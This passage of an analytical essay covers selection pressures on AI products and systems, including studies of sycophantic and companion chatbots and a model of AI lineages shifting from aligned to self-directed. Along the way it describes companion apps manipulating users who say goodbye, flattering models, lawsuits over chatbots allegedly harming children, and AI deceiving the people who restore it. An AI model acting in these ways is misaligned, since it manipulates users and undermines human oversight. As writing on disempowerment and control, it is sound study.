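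The results for voice are more favourable to the market case. People with the expressive voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people using text. At a given level of use, they were also slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot, though this advantage disappeared among people who talked for longer. Average loneliness fell during the trial, but every group used a chatbot, so the researchers can't attribute the fall to ChatGPT.

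*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, including friends, therapists and romantic partners, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The most intensive users were the most likely to have continued using the service. Sustained heavy use was associated with lower wellbeing, and less time with other people in person accounted for much of the association.

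The associations were small, and nearly two-thirds of participants did not complete the second survey. Zhang and colleagues controlled for initial wellbeing, but people whose lives got worse during the year may have turned to chatbots as a result. The study gives reason to suspect that heavy use harms some people, but it doesn't establish how many, or whether they would have done better without the service.

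Some companion apps also try to keep users talking after they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), simulated users chatted briefly with six companion apps and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and identified six kinds of manipulation. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, some pressed the user with questions, and others ignored the goodbye.

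Such replies could increase use without improving the conversation. An app might keep its users longer by leaving them lonely than by curing their loneliness, much as a useless remedy can spread because patients keep taking it. But manipulation may also annoy people enough to drive them away, so it could either help or hurt an app's long-term growth.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI stayed popular while its maker got into serious trouble. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. US states and foreign regulators had investigated it, and private lawsuits alleged that its chatbots had pushed children to suicide and self-harm, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

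Two days after the filing, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy. In their notice, they put the number of monthly users at more than 20 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). So if the alleged harms contributed to the company's failure, they did so mainly through legal trouble and damage to its reputation, not through a mass departure of users.

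How much lawsuits contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy filing is uncertain. The company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The lawsuits may have added to its costs and discouraged investors, but a company can also fail because a popular product earns too little.

The product itself is likely to survive. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that a buyer bid more than $32 million for the platform and that the service will keep operating. Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. The maker failed while its product found a new owner, the reverse of what happened with Internet Explorer. Legal pressure could still improve the service if it makes the buyer protect children better.

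Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised to keep anything the user shared between them. In its later bankruptcy, the company offered its users' conversations for sale or licence along with its models. Someone choosing a chatbot therapist could hardly have judged in advance how reliable that promise was.

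### Products that users would rather did not exist

People may value a product highly and still wish it had never existed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student's social life is worth $100 a month to her if nobody uses a certain platform, $90 if everyone uses it, and $60 if everyone but her uses it. She would want at least $30 a month to quit by herself, so economists who asked only about that would conclude that the platform benefits her by $30 a month. Yet she would pay up to $10 a month to make it disappear for everyone.

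Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this possibility by asking college students about TikTok and Instagram, with a financial incentive to answer truthfully. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, the platforms benefited the students. Also counting the harm that use does to non-users made the effect on welfare negative. Many active users were trapped, in that they would have preferred a world without the platform they used.

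Competition for users would not necessarily remove such a product, because anyone who stops using it while others continue is worse off. Farmers were similarly trapped once their populations had grown too large to feed by foraging.

Results from college students may not apply to older people, whose friendships depend less on these platforms. AI products also differ from social media, because a person who talks to a companion app does little to exclude friends who don't, apart from having less time for them. AI is more likely to become a trap at school or work. Students might use it for essays because their classmates' polished work has raised the standard, even if all of them would learn more without it. Researchers could test this by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI while others kept using it, and whether they would prefer everyone to give it up.

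### Where users gain

Many people pay for AI services, which is evidence that they benefit. The evidence is strongest when users can check the result and are harmed by mistakes themselves. A programmer finds out fairly soon whether code runs, and a shopkeeper notices if an automated stock list is wrong. Payment is weaker evidence when the product flatters its users or when they pay to keep up with others.

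People also seem to judge usefulness more consistently than appeal. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm model's advantage in likeability and engagement faded over the month, while its helpfulness ratings relative to the cold model stayed about the same. A company that selected models by users' helpfulness ratings would have had little reason to make them warmer. But these ratings can still mislead, since people in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial found the sycophantic conversations more helpful.

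In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues found that people learned about as much about politics from a chatbot as from searching the internet themselves. Chatbots are therefore useful for learning about politics, but people who switch to them from a search engine would not necessarily end up better informed. They may gain convenience instead.

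Health advice could bring larger gains, but people may struggle to use it well even when a model has the medical knowledge to help. In a study by the Oxford Internet Institute, participants often didn't know what information a model needed to advise them accurately. The answers also frequently mixed good and poor recommendations, which made it hard to identify the best course of action.

Useful advice also doesn't always make people happier. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, some of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Of these, 75% later reported following its advice, but they gained no lasting wellbeing compared with people who had only chatted casually. The advice may have helped in ways a wellbeing questionnaire doesn't capture, such as improving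 a job application, or it may have been no better than what people would have decided on their own.

AI companions also help some people. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which they reduced loneliness or helped users feel heard, and Kirk and colleagues mention evidence that a companion may have eased suicidal thoughts. These benefits could be large for isolated people even if the average user gains nothing.

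Adoption and wellbeing probably go together for practical tasks whose results users can check. For flattering personal advice, the relationship looks negative, because more people choose the sycophantic model and its users become slightly less satisfied with their social lives. For warmth, the relationship is close to zero over a month. For heavy use of AI companions, it is negative but may not be causal. These effects are small enough to suggest that a few weeks of ordinary use poses little danger to most adults.

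These trials were least able to detect the largest possible harms. They followed adults for about a month, but the lawsuits against Character.AI concern children. Dependence may also take years to develop. Averages can hide rare disasters, such as one death among 1,000 users when the others' lives improved slightly.

The experiments are also limited as evidence about spread, because they measured what people liked or intended to use rather than what they actually used. Someone who prefers a flattering model may still choose another because it is cheaper, writes better code or comes with their phone. The 54.6% preference for the sycophantic version is therefore not a forecast of its market share, and a small harm to wellbeing would have little effect on selection if people chose models for other features.

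## Whether AI must help people in order to spread

Since the industrial revolution, companies have competed for customers and states for power, while people in most countries have become richer, healthier and freer. This is probably the best reason to doubt the comparison with early farming. AI companies sell their products in a modern economy, so the industrial era looks like a closer precedent than the Neolithic.

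### Why industrial competition helped people

Dafoe replies that competition helped people because people were useful. Industrial machines made workers more productive, and later economies depended on educated people who were free to use what they knew. So a state that wanted wealth and power had reason to educate its citizens and keep their support. In terms of the Price equation, the kinds of society that spread fastest were also better for their members. This could change if AI replaces workers more than it helps them, and if governments no longer need popular support.

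The explanation is plausible, but Dafoe doesn't test it against others. People who raise the objection often credit deliberate choices by leaders, such as the founders of the United States. Families also became smaller, which stopped the Malthusian mechanism, where population growth uses up the gains from better technology. If small families were the main cause, living standards could stay high even if many jobs disappeared, provided people had another source of income.

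The modern period may also be misleading because, as Assadi argues, growth has limits and rapid technological change interrupts selection. His example of a disadvantage that has survived is the heavy regulation of nuclear power, which he considers generally safer than fossil fuels. If technology stopped changing, countries with cheaper energy might eventually outcompete the rest.

Assadi's second reason, that selection has had too little time to act on institutions, fits poorly with Dafoe's explanation. If Assadi is right, selection is unlikely to explain why states began to educate and free their citizens, unless they quickly copied successful rivals. The argument also applies less to AI products than to constitutions or energy policies, because developers can replace a model within months.

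### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the point about useful people to economies, states and cultures. They think these systems serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems can't run without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work.

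If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike has little effect on an employer who can use AI instead, and people without wages have less to spend. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. People therefore do most of the producing and buying, and could lose much of both roles.

Companies might hand over control to AI even if they would prefer not to. Suppose two firms use the same AI to choose suppliers, but one has a manager review each decision. If the AI is usually right, the reviews add delay and expense with little benefit, and that firm loses customers to the other. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure in government and culture, and expect companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing both.

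States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even dictatorships need people to staff the police. Kulveit and colleagues mention that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy two generations later. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to make such investments. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare such a state to a country that lives on oil and neglects its people. Norway shows that oil wealth doesn't always have this effect, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

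Culture has a different safeguard, because a custom that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this safeguard fails if AI systems can produce and spread ideas by themselves. They give a mostly harmless example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

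Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off or become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Only absolute disempowerment clearly involves lower wellbeing than today, though relative disempowerment could still be a case of value erosion.

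### Wages and influence

People could keep earning wages even as their economic importance shrinks. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, labour's share of national income falls towards zero, but wages instead approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work.

Suppose the computing power needed to replace one worker could otherwise earn $50,000 a year. An employer would then pay the worker about $50,000, however many computers there were. Suppose also that all income came from work by people or computers. If computers did as much work as the whole human workforce, human workers would receive half of all income. If computers did a thousand times as much, human workers would receive about 0.1%.

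According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo also concludes that much of today's work may never be automated because it isn't essential to growth. That would be good for people who want to keep their jobs, but it doesn't answer Dafoe's argument, because a government has little economic reason to please workers whose jobs aren't essential to growth.

Economists also disagree about wages. Drago and Laine cite a model by Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse as computers take over the last tasks. In another version of the model, some tasks remain for people, and wages fall sharply but later recover. Even a temporary collapse could be disastrous for people without savings.

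### Replies to gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson's main reply, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that people can have income without wages. People own the companies, land and machines, and AI systems own nothing by default, so the profits of an automated economy would go to human owners. Even if AI systems earned wages, developers could keep making more of them until wages fell to the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax the income and give the revenue to people.

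Davidson therefore thinks the more likely danger is that a small number of owners and officials end up with most of the power. That would contradict the claim that everyone loses control, but average wellbeing could still fall. If a thousand people controlled everything and eight billion depended on their generosity, the average would reflect how the eight billion lived. Most people would also depend heavily on the state, which would no longer need their labour, to protect their property or pay them benefits.

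On culture, Davidson replies that people would still be the buyers, and that those harmed by addictive products would visibly do badly while others copied people who were flourishing. As with customs in general, such copying works best when the harm is quick and easy to see. People in the chatbot trials often failed to notice flattery, so they might also fail to notice which of their neighbours it had harmed.

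Davidson also builds a stronger version of the argument, in which there are about 20 leading AI companies in several countries and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt their models. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are not fully truthful and sometimes pursue aims of no value to anyone. Relying on them still brings a competitive advantage. People who worry about this use less AI and start fewer companies, so their share of wealth shrinks. Those who rely on AI come to believe that it is harmless, or that the distant future doesn't matter, and buy models that tell them so.

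Here, selection favors spread over wellbeing in both AI products and people's beliefs. Davidson finds this more convincing than expected, but guesses that everyone losing power after developers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Davidson also expects people to have time to respond, because the problem would develop slowly and AI could help them understand it.

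*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI, rather than with AI systems working alone. These teams could take over much of the economy and culture by being more efficient, even if their work fits human values less well.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. Workers who expect to lose their jobs can strike, protest or elect a government that protects them. They may do so before AI can replace them, because people act on what they expect. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause sudden social conflict, which makes a smooth decline less likely.

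Opposition might stop the process, but it might also fail or cause serious harm itself. It would probably work best early, while employers still needed the strikers.

### Helping people as insurance

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us. Lo and Zhao begin their November 2026 paper with this idea and show why dependence is not enough to ensure kindness. Suppose one kind of AI spends part of its resources on public health, and the healthier population then builds more data centres. Rival AI systems can use those data centres without having contributed to the health care. The helpful kind will therefore spread more slowly than its rivals unless it gets some benefit that they don't.

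Lo and Zhao's model provides such an advantage in five steps:

1. Each copy of an AI system is either aligned or self-directed. An aligned copy spends some of its resources on a service to people, while a self-directed one spends everything on making more copies.
2. Copies in the same lineage inherit a probability of acting in the aligned way. Each copy acts independently, so a lineage can contain both kinds of behaviour.
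3. From time to time, a failure hits all the copies in a lineage at once, because they share the same weights, data centres or power supply.
4. People help some copies recover, and may prefer those that have helped them.
5. Over many generations, the lineage with the fastest compound growth takes over.

"Aligned" here describes only what a copy does. The model does not require an AI system to care about people or to know that helping them will benefit it.

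The last step matters because growth multiplies. A lineage that doubles three times and then loses 90% of its copies ends up smaller than it began. Helping people can slow a lineage's growth a little in most generations but prevent a severe loss in a few.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of generations are normal and 20% bring a failure. In normal generations, self-directed copies leave 2 offspring each and aligned copies 1.5. After a failure, self-directed copies leave 0.1 and aligned ones 1, because people restore only those that helped them. If a share f of the behaviour is aligned, long-run growth per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is:

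G = 0.8 ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.2 ln(0.1 + 0.9f)

Growth is highest where a small increase in f neither raises nor lowers G:

0.18/(0.1 + 0.9f) = 0.4/(2 − 0.5f)

The solution is f = 0.32/0.45, or about 71%. The table compares this lineage with two that always behave in the same way.

| Share of behaviour that is aligned | Average offspring in one generation | Long-run growth per generation | Size after 10 generations with 2 failures, from a start of 1 |
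|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.62 | ×1.10 | 2.6 |
| 71% | 1.46 | ×1.40 | 29.3 |
| 100% | 1.40 | ×1.38 | 25.6 |

The self-directed lineage leaves the most offspring in an average generation but grows most slowly in the long run. The mixed lineage beats the fully aligned one because it grows faster in normal times and keeps most of the protection.

Suppose the AI systems become better at recovering by themselves. Self-directed copies now leave 0.8 offspring after a failure and aligned ones still leave 1, so human help adds only 0.2. A fully self-directed lineage then grows by a factor of 1.67 per generation, compared with 1.38 for a fully aligned one, and the best aligned share is zero. Human help still adds some offspring, but too few to make up for the growth a lineage loses by earning that help.

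When people always restore the right copies, the best share is:

f = p/c − (1 − p)a/h

Here p is the probability of a failure, c is the fraction of normal offspring that a copy loses by being aligned, a is the number of offspring a copy leaves after a failure without help, and h is the number that human help adds. If the result is below 0, the best share is 0, and if it is above 1, the best share is 1. The result is 0.2/0.25 − 0.8 × 0.1/0.9, or 0.71, in the first example and negative in the second.

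### How the incentive can disappear

People will sometimes restore the wrong copies. If their accuracy is 90%, they help 90% of aligned copies and 10% of self-directed ones. In the first example, the best aligned share falls quickly as people make more mistakes:

| Accuracy | Best aligned share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 71% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 80% | 39% |
| 70% | 0% |

At 70% accuracy, people still favour aligned copies by more than two to one, but selection no longer favours alignment. Deceiving the people who decide what to restore would have the same effect as their mistakes.

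Alignment also disappears if AI becomes independent enough. In this example, with perfect accuracy, that happens once copies' own capacity to recover equals what human help would add. The threshold can be much lower. Lo and Zhao calculate that if failures occur in 2% of generations and alignment reduces offspring by 10%, alignment disappears when AI's own capacity to recover reaches about a fifth of what people provide.

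An AI lineage could pass this limit by putting resources into its own recovery. If those resources protect it more than the same amount used to help people, selection favours a complete switch. The switch may then be abrupt, even if the technology improves gradually.

The limit can also be reached without new technology. Suppose people can restore only a fixed amount of AI, and the number of copies grows ninefold. In the first example, each copy then gets a ninth as much help, enough for 0.1 offspring, which is as many as it could produce alone, so alignment no longer gives it an advantage. Self-directed copies in this example can also keep multiplying without human help, so the AI population eventually stays above that size and alignment disappears for good.

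Checking which AI systems deserve help takes work, but everybody benefits when AI behaves better, including people who don't check. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who don't check therefore gradually replace those who do, unless checking brings the people who do it enough private benefit. Even then, too few people may check at the start for AI to respond and make checking worthwhile. The model treats checking as an inherited habit, so it leaves out the usual solution to such problems, which is for governments to fund the work with taxes.

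People may also lose the ability to manage without AI. Lo and Zhao assume that people who stay independent have fewer offspring in normal times but survive when AI fails. If AI fails in 6% of human generations and independence reduces offspring by 30% in normal times, selection favours a population in which only 20% of people are independent. More reliable AI would lower this share further and make people less able to restrict AI. The disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could then happen without anyone deciding to give up control.

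### Too little help to survive

A lineage may stay partly aligned and still do people more harm than good. Suppose each aligned copy does people one unit of good and each self-directed copy does them three units of harm. In a lineage that is 71% aligned, every 100 copies do 71 units of good and 87 of harm. At least 75% would have to be aligned for people to break even. If AI can outgrow humanity without human help, its influence keeps increasing, and in the model the human population eventually shrinks towards zero.

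If AI can't recover at all without people, this doesn't happen. As the number of people falls, they can repair less, so failures shrink the AI population and the human population has a chance to recover. Humanity might still go through long periods of decline.

Luck can matter too. Lo and Zhao simulated a world where a larger human population can restore more AI, and where alignment becomes more worthwhile as that population grows and less worthwhile as it shrinks. In 52% of 1,000 histories run from the same starting point, alignment became high enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. Of the two histories they show in detail, people did better in the one where more early failures slowed the growth of AI while the human population was still building up.

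Controls can produce alignment for a while, but once they end, selection depends on which AIs people help. If people no longer favour aligned copies and alignment reduces offspring by 5%, fully aligned lineages shrink to about 8% of their former size relative to self-directed ones after 50 AI generations. When people continued to favour aligned copies, the simulated populations changed much more slowly. At least 87% of behaviour was aligned on average over the first 50 generations, although in one case the share was falling towards 20%. The populations typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to come close to their final level, or about 300 to 1,100 years at two AI generations a year.

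This is a long time for the conditions to stay the same, and Assadi's point about interrupted selection applies. Developers will probably redesign AI many times before such a slow process finishes. But slow selection makes early observations a poor guide to the outcome, since a population on its way to 20% alignment could look safe for decades.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Much depends on how often whole lineages fail. If failures occurred in 2% of generations instead of 20%, the optimal aligned share in the first example would be zero. Lo and Zhao have no record of past failures from which to estimate the rate, so they drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered plausible, with failures in 0.1% to 5% of generations. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in 2.4% of the combinations, even though Lo and Zhao assumed that AI could not recover by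 itself.

The ranges are guesses, so the 2.4% figure isn't an estimate of humanity's chance of survival. When Lo and Zhao assumed more frequent failures, higher accuracy, cheaper alignment and a lower required share, the condition held in 99.7% of cases. The exercise mainly shows that rescue after failures is a weak incentive unless several factors are favorable at once.

Rewards in normal times are more promising. If people give aligned copies enough extra resources to offset what they lose by helping, full alignment is best no matter how rare failures are. In the first example, this takes a reward worth half an offspring, given only to aligned copies. A reward equal to 20% of normal offspring raised Lo and Zhao's 2.4% to 36.4%. Ordinary payment for useful work might therefore do more to keep AI helpful than any rescue, but only if people can tell useful work from work that merely pleases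 them.

The assumption that copies act independently is also doubtful. Copies of one model share the same weights and often the same instructions, so they may all behave alike. Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case in which a whole lineage always acts together. Such a lineage can't combine the two kinds of behaviour, so selection favours either full alignment or none. In the first example full alignment wins, but it is more fragile. If aligned copies still leave 1 offspring after a failure, full self-direction does better once self-directed copies leave more than about 0.32. If copies acted independently, some alignment would survive until self-directed copies left 0.5.

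Companies and investors do most of the restoring, and they may care more about revenue than about how people's lives go. When Character.AI went bankrupt, a buyer rescued the service, which had millions of users and had allegedly harmed children. But OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o and brought back one that was better for users. Which case is more typical depends largely on whether the products that make money are also good for people.

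Lo and Zhao measure benefit to people by the growth of the human population. This is reasonable in a model of survival, but it doesn't measure wellbeing. Early farming increased the human population enormously, so by this standard it was a great benefit, regardless of its effect on the farmers' health. An AI system that helped people have more surviving children but made their lives worse would count as aligned.

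## The wellbeing of the AI systems themselves

Early farmers multiplied even though their own health got worse. The exact parallel in AI would be a system that companies copy in huge numbers because it works well, even though existing is bad for the system itself. This is possible only if some AI systems have wellbeing, and nobody knows whether present systems do or future ones will.

### Losing enjoyment or consciousness

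Bostrom's 2004 essay describes two ways competition could remove what makes such lives good. Both involve uploads, which are human minds that run on computers and can copy themselves.

In one scenario, uploads hire specialised programs to do parts of their thinking. An upload that hires a better arithmetic program, and later a better planning program, outcompetes one that does everything itself. Human brains combine many abilities in one mind partly because they can't exchange parts, and the most efficient arrangement on a computer may be quite different. Eventually the economy may consist of programs that trade with each other, none of them conscious, and such a society could be rich and technically advanced without containing anyone who benefits.

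In the other scenario, minds stay conscious but give up humour, music, play and idle conversation. Bostrom suggests that people have kept these pleasures partly because they are hard-to-fake signs of health and intelligence. If future minds can prove their abilities more easily, for example by letting an auditor inspect them, minds that only work may displace those that also enjoy themselves.

Both scenarios depend on facts that nobody knows yet. Consciousness may be useful for flexible thinking, in which case competition would preserve it. *Digital Minds* treats the commercial value of conscious designs as highly uncertain. It notes that some prominent researchers are trying to make AI more capable by building in a global workspace, which shares information across the system and may be a sign of consciousness.

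The loss of consciousness would also be an odd case of selection for spread over wellbeing, because a program that feels nothing has no wellbeing to count, so the average might not fall. The world would still have lost something of great value if the uploads had been happy, which is value erosion in Dafoe's sense, but if they had been miserable, losing consciousness could be better than continuing to suffer.

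### Hanson's copied workers

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes in detail how an economy of uploads, which he calls ems, might work. Employers copy the most productive people, so about 1,000 originals supply most of the workforce. They keep copying until almost all wages fall to within about four times the cost of the hardware. Ems work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. Most are copies made for a short task, often an hour long, and then deleted.

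This is the Malthusian trap again, but much faster, because an employer can copy an em as soon as there is a computer to run it on.

Hanson nevertheless thinks most ems would find their lives worth living. Poor ems need not suffer hunger, illness or exhaustion, and they could spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. Since nearly all ems would be poor, poverty would not mark anyone as a failure. Productive people also tend to be happier, and competition would select for productive ems. Hanson expects ems to regard the end of a short-lived copy as forgetting part of a day rather than as death.

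The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) asks why owners would not threaten ems with pain or hunger to make them work harder. Hanson argues in his book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it doesn't work well. Caplan answers that free workers would quit. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union did use pain on forced labourers, who could not quit. Hanson argues that low wages would leave little profit in owning slaves, which makes slavery less tempting but doesn't rule it out. So how well an em lives may depend less on its wage than on whether it can leave or refuse to be copied.

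Caplan also expects employers to copy mainly humble workaholics who serve without complaint. This partly undermines his worry about threats, because employers don't need to threaten someone who loves the work. Such workers could be widely copied and also have good lives. But a worker who never complains may still be unhappy, and an employer who selects for output has little reason to find out.

### Minds that anyone can copy

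*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers digital minds of every kind, including ones quite unlike people. Their numbers could grow as much in years as human populations do in centuries. Companies would have an economic incentive to delete old minds often, because they could immediately replace each one with the newest edition. This could produce enormous numbers of short lives. If dying early is a loss to someone who could have lived much longer, even pleasant lives would involve a great deal of loss.

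Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people. At 1,000 times human speed, a 50-year career would take about 18 days. If 80 million such minds existed alongside 8 billion people, they would experience ten times as much life each year as all of humanity, and would dominate any average of wellbeing weighted by experienced time.

The same freedom of design could make the lives of AI systems extremely good. Pleasure and pain evolved in people because they guided behaviour towards reproduction, whether or not that made people happy. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that this is why the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever reproducing again, while no single meal affects its reproduction as much. Designers could give AI systems pleasures as intense as the worst pains and leave out boredom.

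Designers could also give a mind desires that are trivial to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist. On a simple desire theory of wellbeing, such a mind would be doing well whatever it did. This is hard to believe, for much the same reason as in Parfit's case of the contented addict. A designer who wants an AI's life to go well therefore has to know what wellbeing is as well as how to program it.

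Happy digital minds could create a different problem, because they might have strong claims on resources that people need. If a government paid every person and every digital mind the same basic income, rapid copying could push the payment below what a person needs to survive. Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could serve both people and digital minds well. If digital minds made the economy vastly richer, even 0.01% of its resources might give people almost everything they want.

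### The broiler chicken

People have already bred billions of animals for economic purposes, and this gives some evidence of how breeders' interests affect the lives of the animals they breed. Broilers, the chickens raised for meat, are the clearest case. In numbers, the chicken is the most successful bird on Earth. *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* (Bennett, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of domestic chickens alive at any one time at 22.7 billion, about 15 times the population of the most abundant wild bird, the red-billed quelea. According to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), people slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, and chickens were by far the most numerous.

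Broilers grew about 25 grams a day in the mid-twentieth century and about 100 grams a day half a century later. *In pursuit of a better broiler* cites estimates that 85% to 90% of such improvements came from genetic selection. Farmers slaughter the birds at five to seven weeks, while the chicken's wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, can live 3 to 11 years in captivity.

Fast growth harms broiler chickens because their muscles develop faster than their bones, hearts and lungs. Veterinarians watched about 51,000 birds walk, in 176 British flocks, for a study by Knowles, Kestin and colleagues (2008), *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*. Shortly before slaughter, 27.6% walked so badly that they may have been in pain, and 3.3% could hardly walk. These rates are probably underestimates, because farmers had already killed some of the lame birds and only companies that volunteered took part.

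The birds' behaviour suggests that lameness hurts. *Prioritization of Farm Animal Welfare Issues Using Expert Consensus* describes an experiment in which lame broilers preferred feed containing a painkiller and walked better after eating it. Bennett, Thomas and colleagues cite another study in which keeping broilers alive until nine weeks instead of five raised their death rate sevenfold.

Breeders wanted cheap meat, not lame chickens, but lameness came with rapid growth as a correlated trait. Knowles and colleagues found that flocks walked better if they had longer nights or ate whole wheat, probably because both slowed their growth. Many remedies for lameness would therefore reduce production. Still, competition left some room for improvement. At one of the five companies studied, only 8.5% of birds walked poorly on the researchers' first visits, compared with 23% to 30% at the others.

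Lameness may have become less common since then. *Slow and steady wins the race* (2020) points out that most of the surveys are old and that breeding companies now select against leg disorders as well. Breeders have a financial reason to do this, because birds that die before slaughter earn nothing. They have less reason to correct suffering that doesn't affect the amount of meat.

These birds are thoroughly domesticated. They don't deceive farmers or resist them, and could hardly survive without them. Domestication may therefore be a good reason to expect AI systems to be harmless to people, as Boudry and Friederich argue, but it doesn't ensure that the AI systems themselves will fare well.

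### Whether buyers would pay for better lives

Shoppers could in principle make kinder farming profitable. Many food companies signed the Better Chicken Commitment, a pledge that included a switch to slower-growing breeds. In February 2026, eight firms with 18 brands in Britain, including KFC, Nando's and Burger King, withdrew from it. UKHospitality's *Hospitality industry launches sustainable chicken forum to drive welfare and sustainability progress* gives their reasons: slower-growing birds produce 24.4% more greenhouse gas and need 34.5% more water, and switching to them could cut European production by as much as 44%. The firms promised to improve welfare in other ways. Webb (2026) reports in *Row breaks out over ‘disastrous’ chicken welfare plan* that a charity official called the plan "disastrous", while a poultry vet supported it.

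Cost is another obstacle. Faunalytics' *The Impact Of The European Chicken Commitment* summarises research finding that a similar European standard raised farm costs by an average of 18.5% in six countries. Slower-growing breeds make up only about 5% of British production.

Shoppers may care about animal welfare even when sales are low. Some participants in Royal Veterinary College research thought purchases were a poor guide to people's preferences because labels and production methods are confusing. In China, by contrast, slow-growing breeds made up 22.5% of broilers in 2024, according to *Effects of Different Rearing Systems (Cage vs. Free-Range) on Growth Performance*, and consumers like them for their flavour. Shoppers can taste the difference, but they can't tell from the meat whether the bird was in pain. A trait that benefits the animal spreads more easily when it also changes something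 buyers notice.

### How AI could differ from chickens

Current AI systems may have no wellbeing, in which case copying them does not harm them. There is much better evidence that chickens can suffer. A lame chicken that chooses a painkiller did not learn to do so from human writing about pain, whereas a language model learns from such writing and can produce a moving description of suffering whether or not it feels anything.

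Even if future systems can suffer, making their work pleasant may reduce their performance only slightly. Fast growth harms a chicken's bones and heart, but no similar mechanism makes a program suffer for running faster. Hanson's account of happy workers and Shulman and Bostrom's account of designed minds both rely on this difference. If pleasant work made AI more productive, competition would favour it.

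But a small cost can matter if competition lasts long enough. As an invented example, suppose two systems start with the same number of copies, and the one with the better life costs slightly more to run, so its numbers grow by 1% less each month. After ten years, its share has fallen from 50% to about 23%. Buyers could prevent this by paying slightly more for that system, and the difference would be far smaller than the extra cost of a slower-growing chicken.

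Users might be willing to pay for an AI system's wellbeing. They talk with it, whereas few people who buy chicken ever see a live broiler, and users who grow fond of a chatbot may care how it is doing. But they can judge this only by its behavior, so a company could satisfy them by training the system to appear cheerful, which would be cheaper than finding out whether its life is good.

### Developers' welfare assessments

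Some developers have begun to look for signs of wellbeing in their models. Anthropic included a welfare assessment in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. The company examined which tasks the model preferred or avoided, whether it ended conversations when it had the option, and when it expressed apparent distress or happiness. The model tended to avoid harmful tasks and to end conversations with abusive users. Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 also covered the model's apparent mood and its attitude to its own situation.

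These assessments measure behaviour and self-reports, which are evidence of wellbeing only if they are connected to it. Competition could weaken that connection. Customers probably prefer an assistant that seems content and willing, so developers have a commercial reason to train models to behave that way. A model trained like this would score well on an assessment even if it had a bad life, or no inner life at all. Comparing the model before and after this training could show how much of its apparent contentment came from the training.

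Competition may also limit what developers do with the results. In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its models end persistently abusive conversations in its chat application. This costs the company little, because few customers have such conversations. The decision would be harder if a model consistently avoided a profitable kind of work, such as reviewing insurance claims all day. The developer could give up the revenue, look for a way to make the work better for the model, or train the model to stop showing its reluctance.

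## Competition between developers and ways to restrain it

A developer that makes its chatbot less flattering, or turns down work its models seem to dislike, puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same. If the disadvantage is large enough, those rivals attract more users, money and staff, and other developers have to copy them or shrink. In this way, selection among firms can remove something that everyone in the industry values.

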